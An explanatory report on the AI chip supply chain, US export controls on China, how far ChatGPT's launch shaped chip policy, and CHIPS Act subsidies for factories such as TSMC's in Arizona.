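# Securing the Semiconductor Supply Chain After ChatGPT

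## The chips that advanced AI depends on

A semiconductor chip is a small piece of silicon that stores data or does arithmetic on it. The semiconductor supply chain is made up of the firms, spread over several countries, that design chips, make them and build them into computers. Governments have long cared about this chain because cars, phones and weapons all need chips. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text, on 30 November 2022, they began to care much more about the chips that train and run such systems, and came to see them as strategic goods in their own right. Governments in America, Europe and Asia paid for new factories, and the United States and some of its allies restricted what China could buy, make or rent, though several of these policies are older than ChatGPT. People still disagree about whether the restrictions have slowed Chinese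 AI and whether the delay is worth the drawbacks.

### Why AI takes so many chips

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers. To produce each word of an answer, a computer multiplies big tables of those numbers together. Running a finished model like this is called inference. Training comes first and sets the numbers. The computer passes an enormous amount of text through the model, measures how wrong the model's predictions were, adjusts every number slightly, and repeats. According to *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, training the largest models took weeks or months on thousands of chips. A startup was building a cluster of 22,000 chips, which was considered large at the time.

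An ordinary processor does its calculations mostly one after another. Multiplying tables of numbers breaks up into many small calculations that don't depend on each other, so a chip that does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for video games, work this way. Nvidia, the American firm that leads the market, later added circuits that do little besides multiply tables. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the first of these circuits, from 2017, which multiplied two four-by-four tables and added a third in one tick of the chip's clock, a task that takes 64 multiply-and-add steps. An AI chip is any processor built for this work, whether a GPU or a more specialised design such as Google's TPU.

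A fast processor is useful only if data reaches it quickly, and memory has improved more slowly than processors. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rated speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of the memory beside the processor took more than three years to double. Large models also run across many chips, which constantly pass results to one another. A good AI chip therefore needs fast memory and fast links to other chips as well as a fast processor, and a government that wants to weaken a chip can limit any of the three.

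This computing power is called compute, and it is hard to total because the chips differ so much. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks the industry, measures it in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. A chip's value in H100e is its rated speed in 8-bit operations divided by that of the H100, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1,979 trillion a second. That value is then multiplied by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU is rated at about 2.3 times the H100's speed, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

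The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a rough unit because it is based on a chip's specified speed and ignores memory and links between chips. The H20, which Nvidia cut down from the H100 to sell in China, is only about 0.15 H100e on Epoch AI's figures. But Nvidia kept the H20's memory fast, which matters a lot for inference, so the chip is better at inference than 0.15 suggests.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025 (plausible range 1.25 to 2.2 million). In 2025, roughly half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training and half to serving users. A developer short of compute can therefore run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. Epoch AI estimates that firms worldwide had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The total has grown about 3.3-fold a year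 since 2022, doubling about every seven months.

The argument over export restrictions depends heavily on that growth rate. A country that holds a tenth of the world's compute and can't add to it will hold only about three per cent a year later if the world total keeps growing at the same pace, even if it loses no chips.

### From the design to the data centre

According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon, which design chips mostly for their own data centres, supply much of the rest. All three companies are American, as are the main sellers of the specialised software engineers use to lay out chips. Nvidia has no factory, so like most chip designers it sends its finished designs to a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other companies' designs.

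The foundry is nearly always TSMC, in Taiwan. Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* gives TSMC 75% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, against 6% for South Korea's Samsung and 5% for SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% for the previous quarter, again ahead of Samsung and SMIC. Both figures include simple chips for cars and televisions. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the advanced production that AI needs.

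There are signs of competition in making the most advanced chips. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both released chips of the newest generation, called 2-nanometre, in early 2026. But these were a laptop processor and a phone processor, which are much smaller than AI chips, and larger chips are harder to make without defects.

To make a processor, a foundry uses light to print billions of tiny features on a silicon disc called a wafer. The finest features need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm in the world that makes EUV machines. Its older deep ultraviolet machines still print most of the layers on most chips. A factory can use them to print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this adds steps and spoils more chips. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1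 billion, or roughly €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The company expects demand to exceed what it can build in both 2027 and 2028. China cannot buy EUV machines but still accounted for 23% of ASML's machine sales that quarter.

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips on top of one another so that data can move quickly to and from the processor. Three firms make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and the American firm Micron at 18% (the figures are rounded). SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, therefore have more than four-fifths of the market. The Chinese firm CXMT has 10% of the market for ordinary working memory but no measurable share of the HBM market.

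Advanced packaging then joins the memory to the processor on a single base, with very dense wiring between them. TSMC essentially controls the capacity for the main method, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Packaging and HBM were the two limits on the world's supply of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers used over 90% of the supply of each that year, but only about 12% of the output of advanced processors. TSMC could have made many more AI processors by making fewer chips for phones and laptops, but there wasn't enough packaging capacity or HBM to finish them. It had already raised its packaging capacity about fivefold in two years.

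The finished chip goes into a server, together with ordinary processors, network cards and cooling. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this assembly, and American brands such as Dell and Supermicro also sell servers. Many firms can assemble servers, but ownership is concentrated again once the servers reach data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Many of the heaviest users own almost no compute, and OpenAI rents nearly all of what it uses. Customers can rent chips located in another country, which complicates any rule about where chips may go.

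A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that so few firms can perform that whoever controls them can cut others off. A large market share suggests a chokepoint but doesn't prove one. A better test is whether a buyer that is refused has another supplier to try. A company that Nvidia refused could try AMD, but would lose time and money rewriting its software. A foundry that ASML refused to sell EUV machines would have no other supplier. Memory falls in between, because a buyer refused by one seller could try two others.

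A government's refusal to supply has a different effect from a single firm's, because a government can bind all of its firms at once. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon compete, but all are subject to US law, so the United States can cut off access to chip design even though no single designer could. To cut off access to memory, it needs South Korea's help or a rule that binds Korean firms.

### Two meanings of "securing"

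People use "securing the supply chain" to describe two different aims. One is supply assurance, which means ensuring that a country can get the chips it needs. An earthquake, war or blockade could stop shipments from Taiwan, and the usual remedy is to pay for factories elsewhere, as the United States did when it set aside $39 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The other is denial, which means stopping a rival from getting chips or the means of making them. Politicians often defend both in the same speech, but a step towards one is not necessarily a step towards the other.

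Export controls that keep advanced tools out of China can also reduce the supply of memory chips. Samsung and SK Hynix both run memory plants in China, and for some years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, let those plants import American tools without separate licences. In September 2025 BIS withdrew that permission, effective at the end of the year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The change makes sense as a way to deny China advanced tools, since it gives Washington a say over which ones enter the country. But a plant that has to wait for a licence to replace a tool makes less memory for all buyers, including American ones. Samsung and SK Hynix sell 63% of the world's ordinary working memory, according to Counterpoint Research, and TrendForce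 was reporting widespread memory shortages by mid-2026. The effect on supply depends on how readily BIS grants the licences.

The distinction is harder to apply to factories in allied countries. If the United States helped pay for a chip factory in Japan, the subsidy would count as supply assurance only if the chips would reach American buyers in the emergency it was meant to insure against. Japanese buyers would be competing for the same chips. If the factory's processors still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, a blockade of Taiwan would also keep them from reaching American buyers. The subsidy would therefore be a weak, conditional form of supply assurance, though a firm contract could strengthen it. Paying TSMC to build in Arizona is much more clearly supply assurance, even though the owner is foreign, because the factory is on American soil.

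A sale to an ally secures the ally's supply but not the seller's, and in a shortage it leaves the seller with fewer chips. Foreign revenue does help pay for the next generation of chips, but that includes revenue from China, so counting it as a security benefit would make nearly every export a security measure. Sales to allies affect security mainly by changing what China is denied. They may keep a friendly country from turning to Chinese suppliers, or they may give China access to the chips if the buyer resells them or rents them out.

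American policy has shifted between these two views. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that exempted 18 close partners from licensing and capped the compute that most other countries could buy. The Trump administration rescinded it, and in July 2025 announced a plan to export the whole American "AI technology stack" to allies. Neither policy would have increased America's own chip supply.

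### How American export control works

BIS keeps a list of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It defines each item by its technical features, and AI chips mainly by limits on performance. To send a listed item to certain countries, the seller needs an export licence, which is government permission for that sale. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it, or announce in advance that it will refuse licences for a whole country by default.

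The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations whose activities BIS considers contrary to American security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to supply them with controlled goods, even where a neighbouring firm could buy the same goods freely. The list's weakness is that it covers only the organisations it names. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei, which was on the list, sold its Honor business in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to dealing with American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

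Both tools would be weak if they covered only goods leaving the United States, because most AI chips are made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. BIS applied it to Huawei's chip suppliers in 2020 and widened it to advanced AI chips in October 2022. TSMC, which had been making chips for the Chinese AI chip designer Biren, then needed an American licence to make advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, because its factories used American equipment.

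The rule's strength depends on foundries needing American tools. They currently can't do without them, which gives Washington leverage over a Taiwanese firm that it could never have gained from the Entity List alone. With the companies that make the machines, Washington has relied more on diplomacy, negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments to align their export controls with its own.

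## What ChatGPT's launch changed in the debate over chips

America's main chip subsidy law and its first broad export controls on AI chips both came before ChatGPT, the controls by less than eight weeks. ChatGPT therefore did not start the contest over chips, and any effect it had on chip policy should appear from 2023 onwards.

### Chip policy before ChatGPT

American efforts to keep powerful chips from the Chinese military go back at least to 2015, when the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best server processors to military supercomputing centres in China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the ban a failure. Shell companies kept buying the processors, and China's National University of Defense Technology kept using them to build world-leading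 supercomputers.

In 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, but at first this failed too. Suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States weren't American exports, Allen told The Wire China, a news magazine. The administration closed that gap in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei. It also put SMIC on the Entity List and pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. AI was not the main concern behind these measures, but they taught Washington how to control chips made abroad.

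Around the same time, a small group of analysts began to argue for using that power to protect America's lead in AI. Some worked at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study how AI could strengthen national security. Its 2021 report recommended export controls on China. Others worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and urged the United States and its allies to restrict both chips and the machines that make them. By 2021 several people from the two groups had joined the Biden administration, including Tarun Chhabra, whom former officials describe as a key architect of the controls.

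According to The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, new officials in the Biden administration had instructions dating back to the presidential transition to start work on controls for chipmaking machines. They extended the plan to AI chips, and President Biden approved it by early 2022. Nvidia was then preparing for full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it.

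Former officials may remember their plans as more deliberate than they were, but documents from the time support their accounts. In a July 2021 speech at the AI commission's summit (White House, 2021), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, already listed protecting America's "technological ecosystem" among the aims of its technology strategy. Chhabra described a four-part version of the strategy in a public talk at Brookings (2022), another Washington think tank, a week before the controls came out.

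The money for factories grew out of a different worry, the worldwide chip shortage that began in late 2020. Carmakers had to halt production lines, mostly because they lacked cheap, older chips that have little to do with AI. In his July 2021 speech, Sullivan was already pressing Congress to pass the Senate bill that carried the chip subsidies. Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on 9 August 2022. Sullivan said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the act's $52 billion was meant to restore American leadership in chip manufacturing and research and to reduce dependence on foreign chips.

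In that speech, on 16 September 2022, Sullivan also changed the stated aim of US export controls. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in important technologies. Sullivan said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced processors and memory because so much else depends on them. He said the controls imposed on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had left the Russian military using chips from dishwashers, which he took as evidence that export controls could weaken an adversary over time as well as hold it back.

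The US chip controls were nearly ready in August 2022. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan on 2 August, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises around the island. A former official told The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response to the exercises, but that the exercises made the need to act quickly clearer. Later that month the Biden administration privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China. The full rule followed on 7 October.

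Within days of the rule, Allen wrote that it aimed to strangle China's AI industry. He noted that the limits applied only to chips with very fast links to other chips, the kind that data centres connect to train and run large AI models. An outside reader could therefore see that large models were among the targets well before most people had used one.

### How far attention rose

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published on 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. BIS issued its first AI chip controls in October 2022, during the earlier period, when the 18 sites together published an average of four or five such articles a day.

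The true rise may have been smaller. The researchers found the articles through Google searches, which may favour recent pages, and they left out paywalled newspapers such as the New York Times, which policymakers probably read more. They don't claim to have shown that ChatGPT caused the change, though in most of the outlets at least half the later articles mentioned it by name.

The tone changed as well. Two people independently sorted 400 sentences that linked AI with danger, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute most of the increase to worries about fraud, cheating and other abuse, and to vague warnings about AI in general. Fear of convincing scam emails, for example, gives people no obvious reason to want fewer chips sold to China.

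*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, towns and townships, one before ChatGPT's launch and one after. The same questions went to 524 officials in spring 2022 and to a new sample of 504 a year later. Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share of officials expecting AI's effects over the rest of the century to be negative overall rose from 35% to 55%.

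Support for subsidising American production of semiconductors and AI hardware did not change by a statistically significant amount. The estimated rise was about 0.27 points on a five-point scale among Democrats and somewhat less among Republicans, with a margin of error that included zero. The survey could easily have missed a modest rise, because each official saw only five of the fifteen policy questions, and only about 340 people across both years answered any given question. The list of policies did not include export controls, which local officials have no say over. Still, if ChatGPT had made chips an urgent public cause, the survey should have shown some sign of it, and the only clear changes were in views on regulation.

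Interest in AI also grew in Congress. The House of Representatives had an AI caucus from 2017, but Jerry McNerney, who became its chairman in 2018, told Gulf News that a typical meeting drew about 18 or 20 of the chamber's 435 members. By mid-2023 lawmakers were crowding into briefings, where some asked how AI learns and where it gets its data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, entertained members at a private dinner by having ChatGPT write a speech for them. Hatz and colleagues report that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. The bills that reached a committee vote dealt mostly with the government's own use of AI.

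Interest in AI was rising before ChatGPT's launch. The AI Index (2021), a yearly report from Stanford University, counted more than three times as many mentions of AI in the congressional record in 2019 and 2020 as in the two years before. McNerney's attendance figures suggest that the count rose from a low base while most members stayed away. More than 30 countries and regions had followed Canada in publishing national AI strategies by the end of 2020. Several studies of the press found a steep increase in coverage from around 2014 to 2016, although one found that coverage in leading English-language papers fell after 2018. So the launch sharply accelerated an interest that specialists and a minority of politicians already had.

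### The reasons officials gave in 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to explain its rules when it publishes them, so its reasons from a few weeks before ChatGPT's launch can be compared with its reasons about a year later. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) focuses on weapons and supercomputers. The agency wrote that advanced chips help the Chinese military make faster decisions, run autonomous systems, and design nuclear weapons and missiles, and that they help the Chinese state watch its citizens. It discussed AI mostly in general terms, describing advanced computing as improving data analysis, "including through artificial intelligence (AI) applications", and noting China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030.

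The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the same list of dangers in its October 2023 update, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), but added AI models as a step between the chips and the weapons. It said that advanced AI models, "trained on advanced computing ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips), could improve the design and use of those weapons and surveillance systems. It also said that China wanted the chips to develop and deploy such models and so surpass American military power. Thea Kendler, a senior BIS official, gave much the same account to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter in *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*.

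The 2023 update to US export controls added a category of less powerful chips that could still train large-scale AI, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). BIS also put 13 Chinese organisations on the Entity List for their part in developing large AI models and AI chips for defence, according to JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade*. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that BIS asked the public how to treat customers who use cloud services to develop foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others adapt. Another law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Issues New Export Controls on Semiconductors*, concluded that the 2023 rules aimed "in large part" at holding back frontier models in China.

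Concern did shift towards large AI models, but by less than a comparison of the two texts suggests. Allen had already seen the training of large models as a target in 2022, and BIS had said in that year's rule that it meant to limit China's ability to develop AI for military and surveillance uses. In 2023 the agency explained more exactly how AI leads to military harm. ChatGPT may have helped, since by then officials could write "AI models" and expect most readers to know what they meant.

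The stated reasons for the controls may also differ from the real ones. BIS justifies its controls on grounds of national security or foreign policy, whatever else officials may have in mind. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, told The Wire China that the military justification is "a nice lie" and that the controls are really about economic competition. Ball took no part in the Biden administration's decisions, so he is giving an opinion about its motives. If he is right, the change in wording between 2022 and 2023 is weak evidence of why officials acted.

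### The rush to buy chips

ChatGPT also affected chip policy by raising demand for chips, because companies everywhere wanted to build something like it. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from about $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to about $47.5 billion the following year, and American cloud companies were among the largest buyers.

Chinese companies wanted the same chips but could not legally buy the best of them. Nvidia had responded to the October 2022 rule by designing two modified versions for China, the A800 and H800, which it could sell without a licence. The Wire China reports that Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024 despite the controls, while China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%. Those figures cover all of Nvidia's products and imply that its sales outside China grew about fivefold.

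The AI boom after ChatGPT's launch made Nvidia's A800 and H800 a bigger problem for officials in Washington. China could buy these chips even though they performed nearly as well as the banned ones, which mattered less when few companies were training large models. By mid-2023 Chinese companies had a strong commercial reason to buy them in quantity, and the October 2023 update to US export controls banned the sale of both to China.

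### Did public awareness drive the policy?

The claim that public awareness of AI drove chip policy depends on four separate things being true:

1. ChatGPT made the public and politicians pay much more attention to AI.
2. That attention changed what they wanted done about chips.
3. The officials who write chip policy responded to them.
4. Those officials would have decided differently otherwise.

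There is strong evidence that attention rose after ChatGPT's launch, but little evidence that it changed anyone's view of chips. The press worried mostly about fraud and abuse, and the local officials changed their views on regulation. There is even less evidence that officials responded to public opinion. The people who wrote the 2022 controls had been thinking about AI and chips for years, and they worked mostly out of public view. None of the officials in The Wire China's account credits ChatGPT with any decision about the controls.

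The political pressure on BIS in 2023 came largely from people who already favoured a harder line on China. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a review that year accusing the agency of putting companies' commercial interests ahead of national security. In 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, members of Congress had also been angry that Apple was considering a Chinese supplier of memory chips for iPhones, according to CSIS.

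The argument is more plausible if ChatGPT influenced later policy through officials and executives rather than through public opinion. They could see what a large language model could do and how much Nvidia was selling, and either might have convinced them that chips mattered more than they had thought. This would also explain why the people who already understood the technology did most of the work on policy.

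Rivalry between the United States and China best explains the early measures, because it runs through the whole period, from the restrictions on Intel in 2015 to the Huawei measures and the 2022 controls. CSIS points to China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its military, which made it hard to sell chips to Chinese companies without also supplying the military. But the rivalry had lasted for years, so it can't explain why the controls came in October 2022. The Taiwan crisis and the approaching release of the H100 explain the timing better.

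Russia's war explains less about the chip controls on China than Sullivan's speech suggests. Biden's officials had planned to use the foreign direct product rule against China before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Two people told The Wire China that at a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan asked why the United States shouldn't do the same to Russia if it was going to do this to China. The idea for the controls on Russia came partly from the plans for China. Using the rule against Russia may then have made officials more confident that it worked.

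The chip shortage helps to explain the subsidies for domestic chipmaking but not the export controls, since refusing to sell AI chips to China would not have helped a carmaker short of parts. Lobbying also explains the subsidies better, because chip companies had good reason to press for public money, while their lobbying on export controls pushed for weaker rules. Three American makers of chipmaking machines, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, hired a well-connected consulting firm to argue that the restrictions put them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. One person familiar with those discussions thought they had persuaded officials to keep the rules narrow. Nvidia had less success, and a former Commerce Department official complained that the company "wanted no line to be drawn".

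### If ChatGPT had not come out

The next big step in chip controls after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 would probably have happened without it. By the end of January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to restrict their own companies. The United States had been negotiating with both governments for months before it acted alone in October 2022, and The Wire China reports that the talks sped up after the American controls came out. ChatGPT had been out for only two months when the two governments agreed, so it would have added little to the talks.

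BIS would very likely have updated the rules in 2023 even without ChatGPT. In its first rule, it had asked whether to control a broader range of chips, which suggests that it expected to revise the limits, and Nvidia's workaround gave it a reason to do so. In *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), a client alert, the law firm Wiley said that yearly expansions might become "a regular process".

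It is harder to say how strict the update would have been without ChatGPT. Officials argued for months over the new limits. The Commerce Department, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip much like the A800, but the other three agencies involved and the White House refused. The department might have had more success if Chinese companies had not been rushing to train large models, but this is a guess about a private dispute. The question about cloud services also seems to have come from the boom, because few companies were developing foundation models on rented chips before it.

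ChatGPT's influence probably grew over time. The Biden administration's January 2025 cap on most countries' compute came amid fears that China was getting chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Without a worldwide boom in AI data centres, those countries would have had much less reason to order large numbers of chips, and Washington would have had less reason to limit them.

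Even without ChatGPT, another company would probably have started a similar boom within a year or so. Image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney had opened to the public in mid-2022, press coverage of AI was already growing, and other companies were building chatbots. A delay might have helped Washington. The A800 and H800 could legally be exported to China until the autumn of 2023, and ChatGPT gave Chinese companies a reason to buy them while they could. If the boom had started a year later, those companies would probably have owned fewer of these chips when the ban took effect.

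## Public money for chip factories at home

While American officials worked out how to keep advanced chips from China, Congress paid companies to make more of them in the United States. America's share of the world's chipmaking capacity had fallen from about 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The CHIPS Act gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. Four years after Congress passed it, TSMC is making advanced chips in Arizona, but AI processors from there still have to go to Taiwan before anyone can use them.

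### How the CHIPS Act pays

Companies can get grants, loans and a tax credit. Grants take a long time to arrive. A company applies to the Commerce Department and signs a preliminary agreement, and officials then check its finances, customers and construction plans before making a final award. Even then, the department pays mostly in instalments, each after the company proves it has reached a milestone, such as finishing a building, installing machines or producing a minimum number of chips.

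*Semiconductors* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, describes the penalties for companies that fall behind schedule. Each milestone has a target date, which the company can miss without losing money, and a later due date, after which it loses that instalment. If the company hasn't finished the whole project by its clawback date, the Commerce Department may demand back what it has already paid. Foreign companies can apply, but only for factories in the United States. As of July 2025, agreements covering 27 of the 40 funded projects also required the company to share unusually high profits with the government.

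The first final award under the CHIPS Act came in September 2024, more than two years after the act became law. By the end of January 2025, the Commerce Department had promised 19 companies up to $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans.

The tax credit involves no such negotiation. A company that builds a factory for chips or chipmaking machines can claim back a fixed share of what it spends on buildings and equipment. Congress raised that share from 25% to 35% in 2025. The credit has no overall budget, so its cost to taxpayers grows as companies build more. Companies must start construction before 31 December 2026 to qualify.

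### What TSMC gets in Arizona

In November 2024, Commerce awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans for three factories in Phoenix, which the company expected to cost $65 billion. TSMC then raised its planned investment to $165 billion in March 2025 and to $265 billion in July 2026, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The grant stayed the same, so it covers a much smaller share of the larger plan. The tax credit grows with the plan:

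| TSMC's planned investment | Grant as a share of the investment | Most the 35% tax credit could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 10% | $23 billion |
| $165 billion | 4% | $58 billion |
| $265 billion | 2.5% | $93 billion |

TSMC will get less than the amounts in the last column. Some of its spending, such as the cost of land, doesn't qualify. The first factory also opened before Congress raised the rate, and TSMC may not start all the others before the deadline. But even if only $100 billion of the $265 billion qualified at the full rate, the credit would be worth $35 billion, more than five times the grant. TSMC has to repay the loans, so they save it only the difference between the government's interest rate and a bank's.

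The Trump administration's attempt to get better terms seems less successful than it sounds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that grants should cover "4% or less" of a project's value. TSMC and the memory maker Micron got below 4% by promising to invest more, without giving up any of their grants, and Micron received an extra $275 million. That year's increase in the tax credit could be worth up to $16.5 billion on a $165 billion investment, two and a half times TSMC's grant, so TSMC's total public support has probably gone up.

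### What companies have built so far

Progress varies a lot between the largest projects. The award figures below come from the Congressional Research Service and are upper limits:

| Company | Award | Main purpose | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $6.6 billion, plus $5 billion in loans | Advanced processors in Arizona | First factory producing since late 2024, second due in 2027 |
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Advanced processors, including a new site in Ohio | Ohio opening put back from 2026 to 2030 |
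| Micron | $6.4 billion | Memory, including a new site in New York | New York opening put back from 2028 to 2030 |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Advanced processors in Texas | Missed its original 2024 production date |
| Amkor | $0.4 billion | Chip packaging in Arizona | Production put back from 2027 to 2028 |

Texas Instruments and GlobalFoundries each received about $1.6 billion, mainly for the older kinds of chips that go into cars and industrial equipment.

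TSMC's first Arizona factory makes chips with the 4-nanometre process, which many AI chips use. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona* reports that the share of usable chips there is on a par with that at TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The second factory, for the newer 3-nanometre process, should begin mass production in the third quarter of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reports that TSMC plans to start moving machines into the third in September 2027. Work on the fourth has begun, and TSMC broke ground on the fifth on 4 December 2026, less than four weeks before the tax-credit deadline.

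By April 2026, the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had promised in grants. Intel received $7.9 billion of the money paid out, largely under a special deal. The other companies together had received about $5.2 billion, less than a quarter of what Commerce had promised them. GAO found that companies had reached 24 milestones, about half by the target date, and that nine more were running late. None had yet missed a final due date.

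### Shares and tariffs under Trump

In March 2025 Trump told Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act, arguing that tariffs would bring factories to America without public money. The Commerce Department has not publicly cancelled or cut any of the factory awards, but it has changed what it asks for in return.

The biggest change came at Intel, which had fallen behind TSMC and was struggling to find customers for its factories. In July 2025 Intel said it might cancel its Ohio factory if it couldn't find more customers. The next month the government agreed to take 9.9% of the company in exchange for $8.9 billion. Intel would have received most of this money anyway if it had met the milestones in its Biden-era award, and the rest came from a CHIPS-funded defence programme. The government can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chipmaking business falls below 51%. Intel's finance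 chief said the deal was meant to discourage the company from selling that business.

The government gave up its main way of making Intel build on time. The Commerce Department removed Intel's remaining milestones and agreed to treat its six projects as complete once Intel had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so Commerce counts all six as complete, including the Ohio project, which isn't due to open until 2030.

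A reasonable argument for the deal is that Intel is the only American company that makes the most advanced processors, and the government now has a stake in keeping that business going. If Intel recovers, taxpayers will share in the gains. But owning shares doesn't bring in the customers Intel lacked, and some analysts worry that politics will shape the company's decisions. The AI boom may help Intel more than the government does. In September 2025, Intel agreed to work with Nvidia on products for AI data centres.

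Commerce has since taken shares in several smaller companies. Seven of the nine projects it funded between August 2025 and mid-July 2026 produce materials such as metals and magnets, and the other two involve making or packaging chips. It also cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion from the $11 billion research fund, including $7.4 billion for a national semiconductor research centre. GAO warned that Commerce had no detailed plan for replacing the programmes the law requires.

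Tariffs are meant to encourage companies to build chip factories at home by making imported chips more expensive. At the Arizona ceremony, Trump said "when you make your product in America, your tariff rate is zero", according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion*. If making a chip in Arizona costs 10% more than making it in Taiwan, for example, a 15% tariff on imports would make Arizona the cheaper choice for American customers. But a factory takes years to build, and until it opens buyers must either pay the tariff or get an exemption. A company also has to believe the tariff will last, because it expects to run a factory for decades and a new president could remove the tariff in a day.

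Washington can also bargain with the threat of tariffs. In January 2026, the United States and Taiwan signed a trade and investment agreement that provides for $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring other parts of the supply chain to America. In July, the Commerce Department credited the agreement for TSMC's additional $100 billion for Arizona.

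TSMC gave more weight to its customers. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, thanked American governments for their support but said the money would meet demand from leading American customers. He gave no timetable, saying the schedule would depend on the market. Both accounts could be partly right. AI demand best explains why TSMC is building so much, while pressure from Washington may help explain why it is building more in Arizona.

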